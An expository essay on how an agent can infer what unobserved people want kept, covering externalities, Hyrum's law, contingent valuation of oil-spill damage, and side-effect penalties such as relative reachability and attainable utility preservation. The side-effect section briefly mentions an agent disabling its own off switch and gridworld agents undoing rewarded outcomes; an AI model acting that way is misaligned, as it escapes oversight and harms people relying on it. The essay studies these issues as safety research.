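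An agent can include its doubt about the assumption in its estimate. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that an outside group wants the same as the keyholders, and otherwise estimates a 10% chance that the group wants the screens. Evidence about the keyholders could then raise its estimate for the outside group to at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%, even if it became certain that the keyholders wanted the screens.

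Ignoring outsiders is also an assumption. The simplest explanation of the storeroom involves only the people with keys, and an agent that prefers simple explanations would consider no one else. Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and criticises the habit of choosing one hypothesis when several fit the evidence. His criticism is persuasive for the storeroom because halls with occasional visitors are, if anything, more common than halls without them.

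### Did anyone act on their behalf?

The first premise fails if the keyholders took account of the clinic. They might have done so out of care, or because a law, a contract or a price gave them a reason.

| Reason to take account of outsiders | A case where it works | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Care | The caretaker gives blood and looks after the screens for the other donors | A new caretaker starts and nobody mentions the clinic |
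| Law | Fire rules make keyholders leave a clear route to the exit, which protects visitors too | No rule covers privacy screens |
| Contract | The clinic's hire agreement obliges the hall to store the screens | The agreement covers only the use of the main hall |
| Price | The clinic pays for each visit and would go elsewhere without screens | The committee lends the hall free of charge |

How much evidence such a link provides depends on how likely it is to have worked. Suppose that if the clinic needs the screens, there is a 0.6 probability that the keyholders know this, in which case they always keep them. Otherwise they keep them with probability 0.36. That is about the chance that an indifferent keyholder leaves something alone for 20 days if she has a 5% chance of clearing it each day. If the clinic has no need of the screens, the probability of finding them is also 0.36. Then

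P(screens kept | clinic needs them) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.744

and the likelihood ratio is 0.744 / 0.36, or about 2.1. An agent that began at 50% should move to 67%, and one that began at 10% should move to 19%. Finding the screens has become evidence about people who never entered the storeroom, though not much.

With a link of this kind, the passage of time again counts as evidence. If *k* is the probability that the keyholders would know of the need, and *q* is the probability that they would keep the screens anyway, the ratio is 1 + k(1 − q)/q.

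| Probability that keyholders would know (k) | Ratio after 20 days | Ratio after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 102 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 169 |

After 100 days, an agent that began at 10% and assumes *k* = 0.6 will be 92% confident that the clinic needs the screens, while one that assumes *k* = 0 will still be at 10%. Both agents have the same photographs, which don't favour either value of *k*. The 92% is also fragile because, as with the boxes, a 20% chance that the keyholders would never have cleared the screens anyway would cap the ratio, here at 3.4.

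The calculation assumes that keyholders who know about the clinic want to help it. But they might resent it for leaving the hall in a mess, and keep the screens with a probability of only 0.1 if they knew the clinic wanted them. The ratio would then be (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.36) / 0.36, or 0.57, and finding the screens in place would be mild evidence that the clinic doesn't need them.

### Are there traces somewhere else?

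The clinic may appear in the hall's calendar even if it left no trace in the storeroom. An entry such as "blood donors, main hall, 14 March" would help the agent more than any number of photographs, because it is a different kind of data. Dominitz and Manski's example from survey research is administrative records on the incomes of people who declined to report them. The agent would still have to infer that donors need privacy and that the screens provide it, but it can usually do that from general knowledge.

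A missing entry is evidence against a visit only to the extent that a visit would have produced an entry. If 80% of outside groups that use the hall appear in its calendar, finding no clinic there gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers a 10% estimate that the clinic uses the hall to about 2%. If the calendar goes back only six months and the clinic last came seven months ago, the missing entry shows nothing. The committee may also have arranged the visit by telephone and not entered it in the calendar. The calendar is even less informative about the donors, because it would not list them even if it listed the clinic.

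### When preserving the state continues a harm

In the cases so far, the agent mostly fails to learn what an unobserved party wants. An externality can also mislead the agent, because the state then suits the people who shaped it at the expense of people who didn't.

Suppose a factory is upstream of a village on a river. Discharging *d* units of waste a day instead of treating them saves the factory 10d − d²/2, and each unit causes damage worth 6 to the village.

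| Daily discharge | Factory's saving | Damage to the village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 9 | 49.5 | 54 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 24 | +8 |

A factory that considers only its own costs discharges 10 units. An agent asked to replace the river's control system would correctly infer that the factory's managers want 10. If it also assumed that the villagers resemble the managers, it would conclude that everyone on the river wants 10. Even without that assumption, a reward function fitted only to what the factory did has no term for the village, so the agent would preserve the discharge, which does a net 10 worth of damage every day.

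The usual case for leaving things alone is also weaker here. Shah and colleagues expect arbitrary changes to make a room worse because people have already optimised it. That holds for the people who did the optimising, but the villagers did not optimise the river, so changing it has no such tendency to hurt them. Cutting the discharge from 10 units to 9 would save the villagers 6, while the factory would lose only 0.5. The factory would lose so little because it had already chosen the level that suited it best, and small changes from a person's or firm's best level do them very little harm.

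A price on discharge can make the inference valid. If the factory had to pay the village 6 for each unit it discharged, it would choose to discharge 4 units, and the state of the river would then reflect the villagers' interests as well as the factory's. An enforced legal limit of 4 units would have the same effect. So before an agent treats a river as evidence of what people want, it needs to know which harms the people who shaped the river had to pay for or answer for.

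Some researchers build concern for others into the agent directly. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add to an agent's reward a term for how well other parties can expect to do after the agent has finished:

reward at the end = α₁ × (agent's own reward) + α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

Each V is one possible account of how good the final state s′ is for the others, P(V) is its probability, and the two α's set how much weight the agent gives to its task and to everyone else. (The full formula also discounts the second term slightly for delay.) This would protect the village if the list of V's included the villagers' interests. But the designer supplies that list and its probabilities rather than inferring them. The paper's experiments take place in a small gridworld where agents share tools and a single key.

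Under one variant of the method, an externality can persist even when the agent has the right list. The variant, which was meant to stop agents from causing new harm, replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but gains none for leaving them better off. In the river example, the villagers start at −60. Their term stays at −60 whether the agent leaves the discharge alone or cuts it to 4, so the rule gives the agent no reason to reduce the existing harm.

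Learning from more people's choices can also hurt someone whose choices are missing. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines a measure of this, the effect on party *m* of including party *n* in the training data:

Γ(n, m) = θ(m) · (ψ − ψ₋ₙ)

Here θ(m) lists how much *m* cares about each outcome, ψ is what the trained system does to those outcomes, and ψ₋ₙ is what it would have done without *n*'s data. Suppose an agent learns from the playgroup's habits to clear more floor, and so becomes half as likely to keep the screens. The clinic cares only about the screens, so including the playgroup harms it, though nobody in the playgroup meant to. However, calculating the harm requires θ(m), the preferences of the party that the training data left out.

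### Hyrum's law

Software has the best-documented cases of people who depend on a system without having shaped it. A library's maintainers publish an interface, which describes what other programs can use the library to do and what they will get back. Outside programs come to depend on much more than it describes. Google's book on software engineering calls this Hyrum's law: once an interface has enough users, every observable behavior will have somebody depending on it, whatever the maintainers promised.

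The book's example is the order in which a program lists the items in certain collections. Experts advise against relying on this order, but some programmers do. Some languages deliberately shuffle the order to discourage this. Other programmers then used the shuffling as a source of random numbers, so removing it would break their programs too.

The law follows from arithmetic. If each outside program has an independent 0.1% chance of relying on some quirk, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 100 programs does. With 1,000 programs the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, a developer's blog post, suggests that in practice surprisingly few users are enough.

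A case from January 2026 shows how little of this may be visible from inside the system. The network company Cloudflare runs a service that looks up the numerical address behind a web name. Some names are aliases for other names, and the service used to list the alias before the address. Neuteboom's *What came first* describes how a change intended to save memory made some replies list the address first. Most programs could handle this. But a standard Linux function reads the list once from the top and skips any address that it can't yet connect with the name it was looking up, so it treated these replies as empty. Three models of Cisco network switch also restarted repeatedly.

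The change had spent four weeks in Cloudflare's testing environment before its worldwide release. No test checked the order, because the 1987 standard says only that a reply is "possibly" prefaced by aliases. Neuteboom does not mention an AI agent, but an agent asked to save memory could easily have made the same change. It would have seen that the code put aliases first, but not that a switch in someone's office depended on that order. Cloudflare restored the old order and intends to keep it, partly because some of the affected devices may never receive an update. It has also proposed a change to the standard. The next agent to read about that code can learn that outside users depend on the order, because people have now written this down.

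### How many outside programs break?

*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of breaking changes. The studies find that many more programs are exposed to these changes than are harmed by them.

| Programs studied | Finding |
|---|---|
| Users of Pharo, a programming environment | Changes potentially affected 61%, and 5% reacted |
| Users of Java libraries, first study | A median of 2.5% felt an impact |
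| Users of Java libraries, second study | Breaking changes affected 7.9% |
| Java programs updating a library to its latest version | 11.6% of updates broke something |
| The same, for programs that use a library's internal parts | 20.6% of updates broke something |

Most changes to a library harm few of the programs that use it, but this should reassure an agent only somewhat, because a few per cent can be many programs. The most popular Java libraries have over 30,000 known users each, and 2.5% of 30,000 is 750. The figures also have a selection problem. In one study, developers ignored 69% of new releases, so many programs escaped harm only because nobody updated them. And a Pharo program that didn't react to a change may have been broken and abandoned.

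The last row of the table covers programs that use parts of a library its maintainers have marked as private. The programs' owners depended on those parts despite the warning, which is an example of Hyrum's law.

The review also includes something close to a measurement of the likelihood ratio. In a study of Java libraries, popular functions broke at roughly the same rate as unpopular ones, possibly because maintainers often don't know which functions are popular. If maintainers knew which functions outsiders relied on and protected those, a function's survival would be evidence that outsiders needed it. On average, other libraries never use 87% of a library's public functions. So an agent that finds a public function has survived for years has learned very little about whether anyone outside still calls it.

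Complaints give outsiders some influence over the code. When a change hurts users, some of them report it, and maintainers may restore the old behaviour. The blog post on coding agents points out that old code has been through years of real use, while an agent's rewrite has been through none. This is a good reason to be wary of rewriting code wholesale, but it doesn't help an agent decide which lines matter, because people seldom report behaviour that works. Complaints may also go to the wrong place. In a study of JavaScript packages, 58% of the failures came from libraries that the affected program used only indirectly, through another library. The program's developers may never have heard of the library that broke it.

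### Future people and animals

Some parties could not have shaped the present state under any circumstances. People who will live beside the river in 2100 have made no choices about it and left no traces in a calendar. Two of the links remain, because present people may have acted for them, for instance by planting a slow-growing wood or passing a law to protect groundwater, and because they will resemble present people in some respects. They will almost certainly want drinkable water, but an agent has much less reason to think they will want the same footpaths. The river's pattern of harm can also recur over time. If the factory buries its waste in a pit that will leak in 80 years, the river looks clean today, and everybody whose choices an agent can observe is content with it.

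Animals make choices, but not about what people build. A heron that fishes below a weir shows that the spot is better than others within reach, but not that she prefers the river with the weir, since she was never offered the river without it. Animals in a managed river get most of their protection from people who acted for them. A fish ladder beside a weir is good evidence that salmon need to get past, because somebody paid to build it. A weir with no ladder is weak evidence that no fish need one, since the builders may never have checked.

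## How do economists value a change for people who leave no record of choice?

Most rivers are free to visit, so no price measures what people lose when one becomes dirty. For people who visit the river or live beside it, environmental economists can estimate some of the loss from other things those people pay for. For everyone else, economists turned to surveys, and they have argued for decades about whether the answers are useful at all.

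### Travel costs and house prices

The travel-cost method treats the cost of getting to a place as its price. Carson (2012) explains in *Contingent Valuation* that people face different costs of reaching a place such as a fishing site, so an economist can estimate a demand curve from the number of trips they make.

Suppose four towns lie at different distances from a free swimming spot on a river, and the people in them have similar tastes and incomes. The table shows how many trips each person makes in a year and what the trips are worth to her beyond their cost.

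| Cost of a return trip | Trips, clean river | Trips, dirty river | Gain, clean river | Gain, dirty river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 3 | 2 | £22.50 | £10 |
| £10 | 2 | 1 | £10 | £2.50 |
| £15 | 1 | 0 | £2.50 | £0 |
| £20 | 0 | 0 | £0 | £0 |

When the river is clean, people make one fewer trip for every extra £5 a trip costs, and at £20 they stop coming. Someone in the nearest town pays only £5 a trip, but people further away pay more, which shows that a first trip can be worth much more than £5. Her gain is the area of the triangle under the demand curve and above the cost, or ½ × 3 × (£20 − £5) = £22.50. If the river becomes dirty, it falls to ½ × 2 × (£15 − £5) = £10, so she loses £12.50 a year. With 1,000 people in each town, the total loss is £22,500 a year.

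The calculation fails if keen swimmers have moved to the nearest town, because the extra trips from there would then reflect their tastes as well as the low cost of travel.

Hedonic pricing uses house prices instead. If a house by a clean stretch of river sells for £6,000 more than an identical house by a dirty one, buyers are paying about £6,000 for the cleaner water. Real houses differ in many other ways, so economists use statistical methods to separate the effect of the river from that of, for example, an extra bedroom. They can also look at what people spend to avoid a harm, for example on bottled water.

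### Weak complementarity

The travel-cost table shows no loss for the fourth town, where nobody swims in the river whether it is clean or not. That is correct only if the people there don't care whether the river is clean. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler set out this condition, called weak complementarity, in 1974. It holds if there is some cost at which a person would stop making trips to the river, and if she would then place no value on the river being clean. According to *Can Weak Substitution be Rehabilitated?*, Mäler credited the original insight to a 1966 work by Stevens.

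Her full value for a clean river has two parts:

value = (gain from trips when clean − gain from trips when dirty) + N

N is what she would pay for a clean river if trips were too expensive for her to make any. (To make the formula exact, economists use demand curves that hold her overall satisfaction constant.) Weak complementarity sets N to zero, so economists can infer the whole value from her trips. It is an extreme linking assumption because it specifies what non-visitors want without any evidence from them.

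Economists can't infer N from her trips, because she doesn't control how clean the river is. As with the other group's padlock, how much she cares about it doesn't affect what she does, so she would make the same trips whether N were zero or £1,000.

*A Revealed Preference Feasibility Condition for Weak Complementarity* shows that an economist can observe that she stops making trips at some cost, but not that N is zero. Choices can sometimes rule out an N of zero, but they can never confirm it. *What's the Use?* adds that even ordinary estimates of the value of trips depend on a restriction on preferences that nobody can test. The £22,500 therefore depends on an assumption as well as on observed behaviour.

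### Nonuse value

Nonuse value is the value people place on something existing even if they never use or visit it. Carson credits John Krutilla's 1967 article *Conservation Reconsidered* with explaining that market choices generally don't reveal this value. Nonuse value by definition violates weak complementarity, the assumption that people who make no trips to a place don't care about changes to it.

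The omission can be large even if each person cares only a little. Suppose 100,000 people in a distant city never visit the river, but each would pay £1 a year to keep it clean. If it becomes dirty, their total loss is £100,000 a year, more than four times the travel-cost estimate. Similarly, a retired actor who will never enter the hall again may still want the costumes from the drama group's first production kept in the storeroom.

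People sometimes act on nonuse value, for instance by voting or giving money. But Carson notes that the United States holds no national votes on such questions and few local ones. Donations probably understate the value, because someone who wants the river protected can leave others to pay for it.

### The Exxon Valdez survey

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Carson cites an estimate of only $4 million for lost recreation in the Sound. But a federal court ruled that year that polluters could also have to pay for lost nonuse value, and the State of Alaska commissioned a survey to measure it.

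The survey used contingent valuation, which describes a change to people and asks what they would pay to bring it about or prevent it. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports that the questionnaire took 18 months to develop, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of about 1,600 American homes and interviewed 1,043 people for around 40 minutes each, a response rate of 75%.

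Almost half of the interview was explanation. Interviewers showed maps and photographs of the Sound and said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds. They added that the spill threatened no bird species with extinction and that scientists expected bird numbers to recover within three to five years. They then described a plan to prevent a second such spill, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound. After listing some good reasons to vote against the plan, they asked how the person would vote if the plan meant a one-off tax on their household. Each of four random groups heard a different tax amount.

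| Tax | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Carson and colleagues asked people to vote because voting gives them little reason to exaggerate. If the government can make everyone pay, people who value the plan at more than the tax do best by voting for it, and everyone else does best by voting against it.

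Interviewers followed up with a second amount, higher for people who had voted for the plan and lower for the rest. The two answers put each person in a range, such as $30 to $60. Counting everyone at the bottom of their range gives the lowest average that fits the votes:

0.029 × $5 + 0.150 × $10 + 0.157 × $30 + 0.157 × $60 + 0.132 × $120 + 0.088 × $250 ≈ $53.60

The remaining 29% would not pay even $5, so they count as zero. When Carson and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the votes instead, the average was $97 and the median was $30. They multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households and reported a loss of $2.8 billion. Using the $53.60 would have given $4.87 billion.

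To be cautious, they also counted "not sure" as a vote against and showed nobody a photograph of an oiled bird. Another organisation repeated the survey two years later and got almost the same results, which suggests that the answers were stable but not that people would really have paid. The total probably includes some use value, because about a third of respondents thought they were likely to visit Alaska.

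Exxon spent over $2 billion on responding to the spill and restoring the area, then settled with Alaska and the federal government for $1 billion. The Coast Guard later introduced a programme much like the one in the survey. When a tanker with faulty steering was about 100 feet from the rocks, one of the programme's escort ships pushed it clear.

### What the 1993 panel recommended

Exxon had sponsored its own research, which concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency writing the rules on damage from oil spills, appointed a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to decide whether the method was good enough to use. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails" for nonuse value, and no method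 other than surveys that could measure it. But without such trails, nobody could check the surveys against behaviour either. The panel therefore set strict conditions:

- Interview a random sample, preferably face to face, and keep the number of people who don't respond low.
- Ask for a vote on a specific payment, and let people decline to answer.
- Ask what people would pay to prevent damage, not what compensation they would accept for it.
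- Describe the programme accurately, and remind people of similar places that are undamaged and of other things they could spend the money on.
- Ask people why they voted as they did, and check that they understood and believed the description.
- When in doubt between two designs, choose the one likely to give a lower figure.
- Show that people would pay more to prevent more damage.

Compensation is the correct measure for damage that has already happened, but the panel expected people to exaggerate how much they would need. It placed the burden of proof on whoever designed the survey. It concluded that a survey that met these conditions could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". The Alaskan study had already done most of what the panel advised, but it had not asked separate groups to value different amounts of damage.

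### The Deepwater Horizon survey

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Economists working for the government spent over three years designing a survey, and this time included a test of whether the amount of damage affected the answers. Between October 2013 and July 2014, nearly 150 interviewers questioned 3,656 adults face to face, with a response rate of 48%.

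The interviewers told people that another spill would happen within 15 years and asked them to vote on whether to pay a one-off tax for a programme that would prevent its damage. Some people heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about bottlenose dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| Tax | For, smaller set of damage | For, larger set of damage |
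|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52% | 58% |
| $65 | 44% | 49% |
| $135 | 36% | 38% |
| $265 | 28% | 35% |
| $435 | 24% | 28% |

Support fell as the tax rose and was higher for the larger set at every tax level, as one would expect if people were weighing the cost against the damage. On average, households would pay at least $136 to prevent the smaller set and at least $153 to prevent the larger. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives $17.2 billion. The government settled the case in 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The reasoning behind the settlement is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey affected it.

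The $17 difference between the two averages is about 1.8 times its standard error, so chance could fairly easily have produced a good part of it. Adding dolphins, corals and turtles raised the value by only an eighth, and readers may disagree about whether that is too little.

The $153 also depends heavily on the people who voted for the programme at the highest tax. They were 28% of their group, and they account for about 0.28 × $435 = $122 of the average. If 10% of the people at every tax level voted for the programme only to show approval and would not have paid anything, removing their votes would lower the average by 0.10 × $435 = $43.50.

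### Would people really pay?

The Total Value Team's *A Behavioral Model of Voting in Contingent Markets*, a draft memo from the Deepwater Horizon study, discusses two common suspicions about such votes. One is that people promise more than they would pay because no money changes hands, which is called hypothetical bias. The other is that people vote yes to please the interviewer or for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause.

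Some experiments support the charge of hypothetical bias. Arrow and colleagues describe one in Montana about keeping water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn. Researchers asked some people whether they would donate money for this and asked others to donate on the spot. More people said they would give than actually gave, though the amounts were similar. Carson cites a review of such experiments in which the median hypothetical payment was 1.35 times the real one.

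Carson doubts that these results apply to a good survey. Experimenters often tell participants repeatedly that their answers will have no effect, whereas the Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon surveys presented the vote as a way to influence the government. Donations are also a poor comparison, because someone who wants the rivers protected has a reason to tell a researcher that she would give, which encourages a fundraising appeal, and a reason to let others pay once the appeal is made.

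Carson also reports that, across 616 pairs of estimates from 83 studies, survey estimates were on average 0.89 times those based on travel costs, house prices and other behaviour. This is good evidence against a general tendency to exaggerate, but it covers only things whose value behaviour can reveal, such as fishing trips. People have no comparable experience to help them judge what deep-water corals are worth to them. Carson also notes a problem with the published studies, which tend to find either close agreement or a huge gap. This suggests that researchers publish the results they expected.

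Real ballots are a better test, because people sometimes vote on places they will never visit. Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, reviewed research done between the Exxon and BP oil spills. Carson cites their conclusion that surveys worded almost the same as a ballot question predicted the result quite well. The surveys understated support if researchers counted "don't know" as a vote against. Few such comparisons exist, however.

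### Does the amount of damage matter?

In a study from the early 1990s, people in a shopping mall were willing to pay as much to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Arrow and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with consistent preferences, since if saving the first 2,000 birds is worth a fair sum, saving another 198,000 should be worth something too.

Carson replies that the questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the population, with 2,000 being "much less than 1%" and 200,000 "about 2%". Many ecologists might also have considered that difference minor. When the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the study in the same mall with 1% and 10%, people offered noticeably more for the larger share. Carson had earlier found 30 studies in which people would pay more for a larger amount of what was on offer. People valued the larger programme at almost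 twice as much as the smaller in two large studies, one on pollution off Los Angeles and the other on a conservation area in Australia.

So people do sometimes respond to amounts, but the critics want a stricter test. The value of saving one lake, plus the value of saving a second once the first is safe, should equal the value of saving both. In 1994, Diamond and Hausman wrote in *Contingent Valuation* that no survey they knew of had passed such a test. Carson objects that the test asks people to imagine they have already paid for the first lake, and points out that students failed a similar test with coffee and pizza. If people are also inconsistent about ordinary goods, the fault may not lie with surveys, but anyone who needs a figure for two lakes still has to choose between the sum of the separate values and the value people give for both together.

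### Hausman's rejection

Hausman (2012) concluded in *Contingent Valuation* that the method is hopeless and that respondents are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Besides hypothetical bias and insensitivity to amounts, Hausman objects to the large gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. Carson answers that economic theory predicts a large gap for things that money can't easily replace, and that gaps of similar size appear in markets. The gap still matters for measuring damage, because the $153 is what a household would pay to prevent the next spill, and the compensation it would want for the last one might be far higher.

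The hardest objection to dismiss is that respondents invent their answers. Only about half of the people in the Alaskan survey named the Exxon Valdez spill when asked about major environmental accidents, and few can have had a view about escort ships. They might still have formed a sincere view during the interview, as jurors do during a trial. But then the survey measured what people wanted after twenty minutes of instruction, which may differ from what they wanted before it. The blood-donation clinic's staff would be easier to ask, because they already know what the screens are for.

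Hausman would give these surveys "zero weight in public decision-making" and leave the decision to elected politicians and to experts who work out what it would cost to restore the environment. Carson replies that an expert's measure of habitat has no direct connection with what the public wants. Taken to an extreme, such a measure could allow someone to destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and restore some prairie in Nebraska instead. Carson also argues that leaving out nonuse value amounts to setting it at zero, which is probably never right. An article in Choices (1993) had similarly argued that the reasons for counting nonuse value are matters of principle, while the reasons for leaving it out are only practical.

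That argument is a convincing reason to think nonuse value exists, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is accurate. Haab, Interis and colleagues dispute Hausman's reading of the evidence in *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), but they don't claim that the debate is over. The surveys seem good enough to show that the loss from the Alaskan spill was far more than $4 million. They are much weaker evidence that it was $2.8 billion rather than, say, $1.5 billion.

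### Whom to ask

Economists could learn about people with no record of choice only by collecting a different kind of evidence, and they had to decide in advance whom to collect it from. The Exxon Valdez survey left out households that didn't speak English. In the Deepwater Horizon survey, 52% of the sample never gave an interview. Without assumptions about those people, support for the programme at $435 could have been anywhere from 13% to 65%. The economists addressed this with statistical weights and a follow-up survey by post, which both required a list of the homes that had not responded.

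Even with a good list, researchers must decide how large an area to sample. Arrow and colleagues mention a study of another oil spill, the Nestucca, that sampled households only in Washington State and British Columbia. The researchers may have assumed that people elsewhere would care too little to be worth interviewing, or they may have stopped there because those two governments were paying for the study.

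## What can an agent do when it cannot infer what people want kept?

An agent asked to clear a storeroom can't run a large survey first, and it may not know whom to ask. But it can limit how much it changes, give some weight to people it has no evidence about, ask the people it can reach, or give others a chance to object before the change is final. These options differ in how much they slow or limit the agent's work and in how well they protect people the agent hasn't observed, such as those at the blood-donation clinic.

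### Limiting change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward of a cautious agent at each step as

task reward − β × d(present state, baseline state).

The baseline is the state used for comparison, d measures how far the present state deviates from it, and β sets how much weight the penalty gets. The penalty doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so an agent can apply it without any evidence about the keyholders or the clinic.

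Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, counts the options that the agent has destroyed:

d = (1/n) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0)

The sum covers all *n* possible states *s*. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can reach state *s* from state *x* with certainty, and 0 if it can never reach it.

Suppose the storeroom contains the clinic's screens and four broken chairs, and the agent can keep each of these five items or dump it for good, which makes 32 possible states. If the agent dumps the screens, it can reach only the 16 states without them, so the penalty is 16/32, or 0.5. The penalty for dumping one broken chair is also 0.5. There is no penalty for moving the screens to another wall, because the agent can move them back.

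Suppose the screens take up as much floor as all four chairs. Dumping the chairs leaves two reachable states, so the penalty is 30/32, or 0.94. An agent that has to throw something away to fit the new tables will therefore choose the screens. The penalty treats everything in the room as equally worth keeping, so it favours getting rid of one bulky thing over several small ones.

Relative reachability also measures only what the agent itself can still do. If the agent locks the screens in a warehouse and keeps the only key, it receives no penalty because it can still bring them back, even though the clinic's staff can't.

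### What would have happened anyway

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues tried the starting state as a baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. The agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. It then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

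Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, but it can miss delayed effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for opening the door, but once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start of the task, although that baseline can lead an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

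In the storeroom, it isn't even clear what would happen if the agent did nothing. The committee might hire a skip and dump the screens itself. In that case the baseline already includes the clinic's loss, and the agent can dump them without penalty. Likewise, the agent gets no penalty for letting existing harms continue, because the baseline includes them too. The factory upstream of the village, for example, would discharge its waste with or without the agent.

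### Keeping goals and future tasks possible

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a list of extra reward functions and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

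Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to score on goal *i* after that action. Suppose the agent could score 10, 10 and 20 on three goals if it did nothing. If dumping the screens cuts the first score to zero, the fraction is 10/40, or 0.25. If hiring a van raises the third score from 20 to 30, the fraction is also 0.25. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off switch gains the ability to pursue its goals for longer.

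The goals can be random. In one test, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. A good value for λ is harder to find. When λ was above 1, the agent never completed its task, because doing so would have ended its chance to pursue anything else. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent does something useful. In the storeroom, though, the first value that lets the agent free enough floor may also let it dump the screens.

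The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a reason for caring about lost options, which is that somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. When actions have certain results, the agent's extra reward at the end of its task is

β × Σ F(i) γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′).

F(i) is the probability of future task *i*. Nᵢ is the number of steps the task would take from where the agent stopped, and Nᵢ′ is the number it would take if the agent had done nothing. Suppose putting up the screens would have taken 10 steps. With γ at 0.99, this task contributes 0.90 times its probability. If the agent buries the screens behind the new tables and the task takes 40 steps, the 0.90 falls to 0.67. If it dumps them, the task contributes nothing.

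With Nᵢ′ included, the agent gains nothing by keeping tasks possible that would otherwise have become impossible. The table shows the average number of mistakes per run with and without this baseline. A small neural network estimated the future-task rewards.

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Hits the vase | Traps the box | Traps boxes while collecting three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
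| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.04 |

An exact calculation with the baseline made no mistakes on the smaller tests but ran out of memory on the one with three coins. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the start did badly once its task required something irreversible, such as collecting a coin. After that step it had lost the reward and had no reason to avoid further damage.

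All three methods can block changes that people want. An agent that may not destroy options has as much reason to keep mouldy curtains as the costumes, and a heavier penalty protects both. The future-tasks method could do better if a designer gave the clinic's task a high probability. But Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible final state as equally likely, so screens around a donor's bed count no more than screens on the roof. They suggest learning the probabilities from people, but the agent would then have to find the right people to learn from.

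Most of this work dates from before 2022. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes by language-model agents at the evaluation stage. *HarvestBench* (2026), for instance, measures whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions. But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts one of the older penalties, attainable utility preservation, to language models. It replaces the extra goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and tightens the penalty after each observed harm. If the clinic's loss went unnoticed for eleven months, the penalty would not tighten in response until then.

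### Counting other people's prospects

An agent that protects its own options can miss harm to people whose options are different, as with the warehouse. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid this by adding other people's prospects to the agent's reward, using a list of what those people might want. The agent can use the average score over the list, the worst score, or an average that gives no credit for improving on the starting state.

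A test with a doll shows how these versions differ. The first agent decides where to leave a doll that several other agents will each want to play with later. If it maximizes the average score, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it maximizes the worst score, it shortens the longest walk. If it gets no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

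In another test, two agents work at the same time and share the only key to a factory. Each loses a point per step, and the second agent can't finish unless the first gives up the key.

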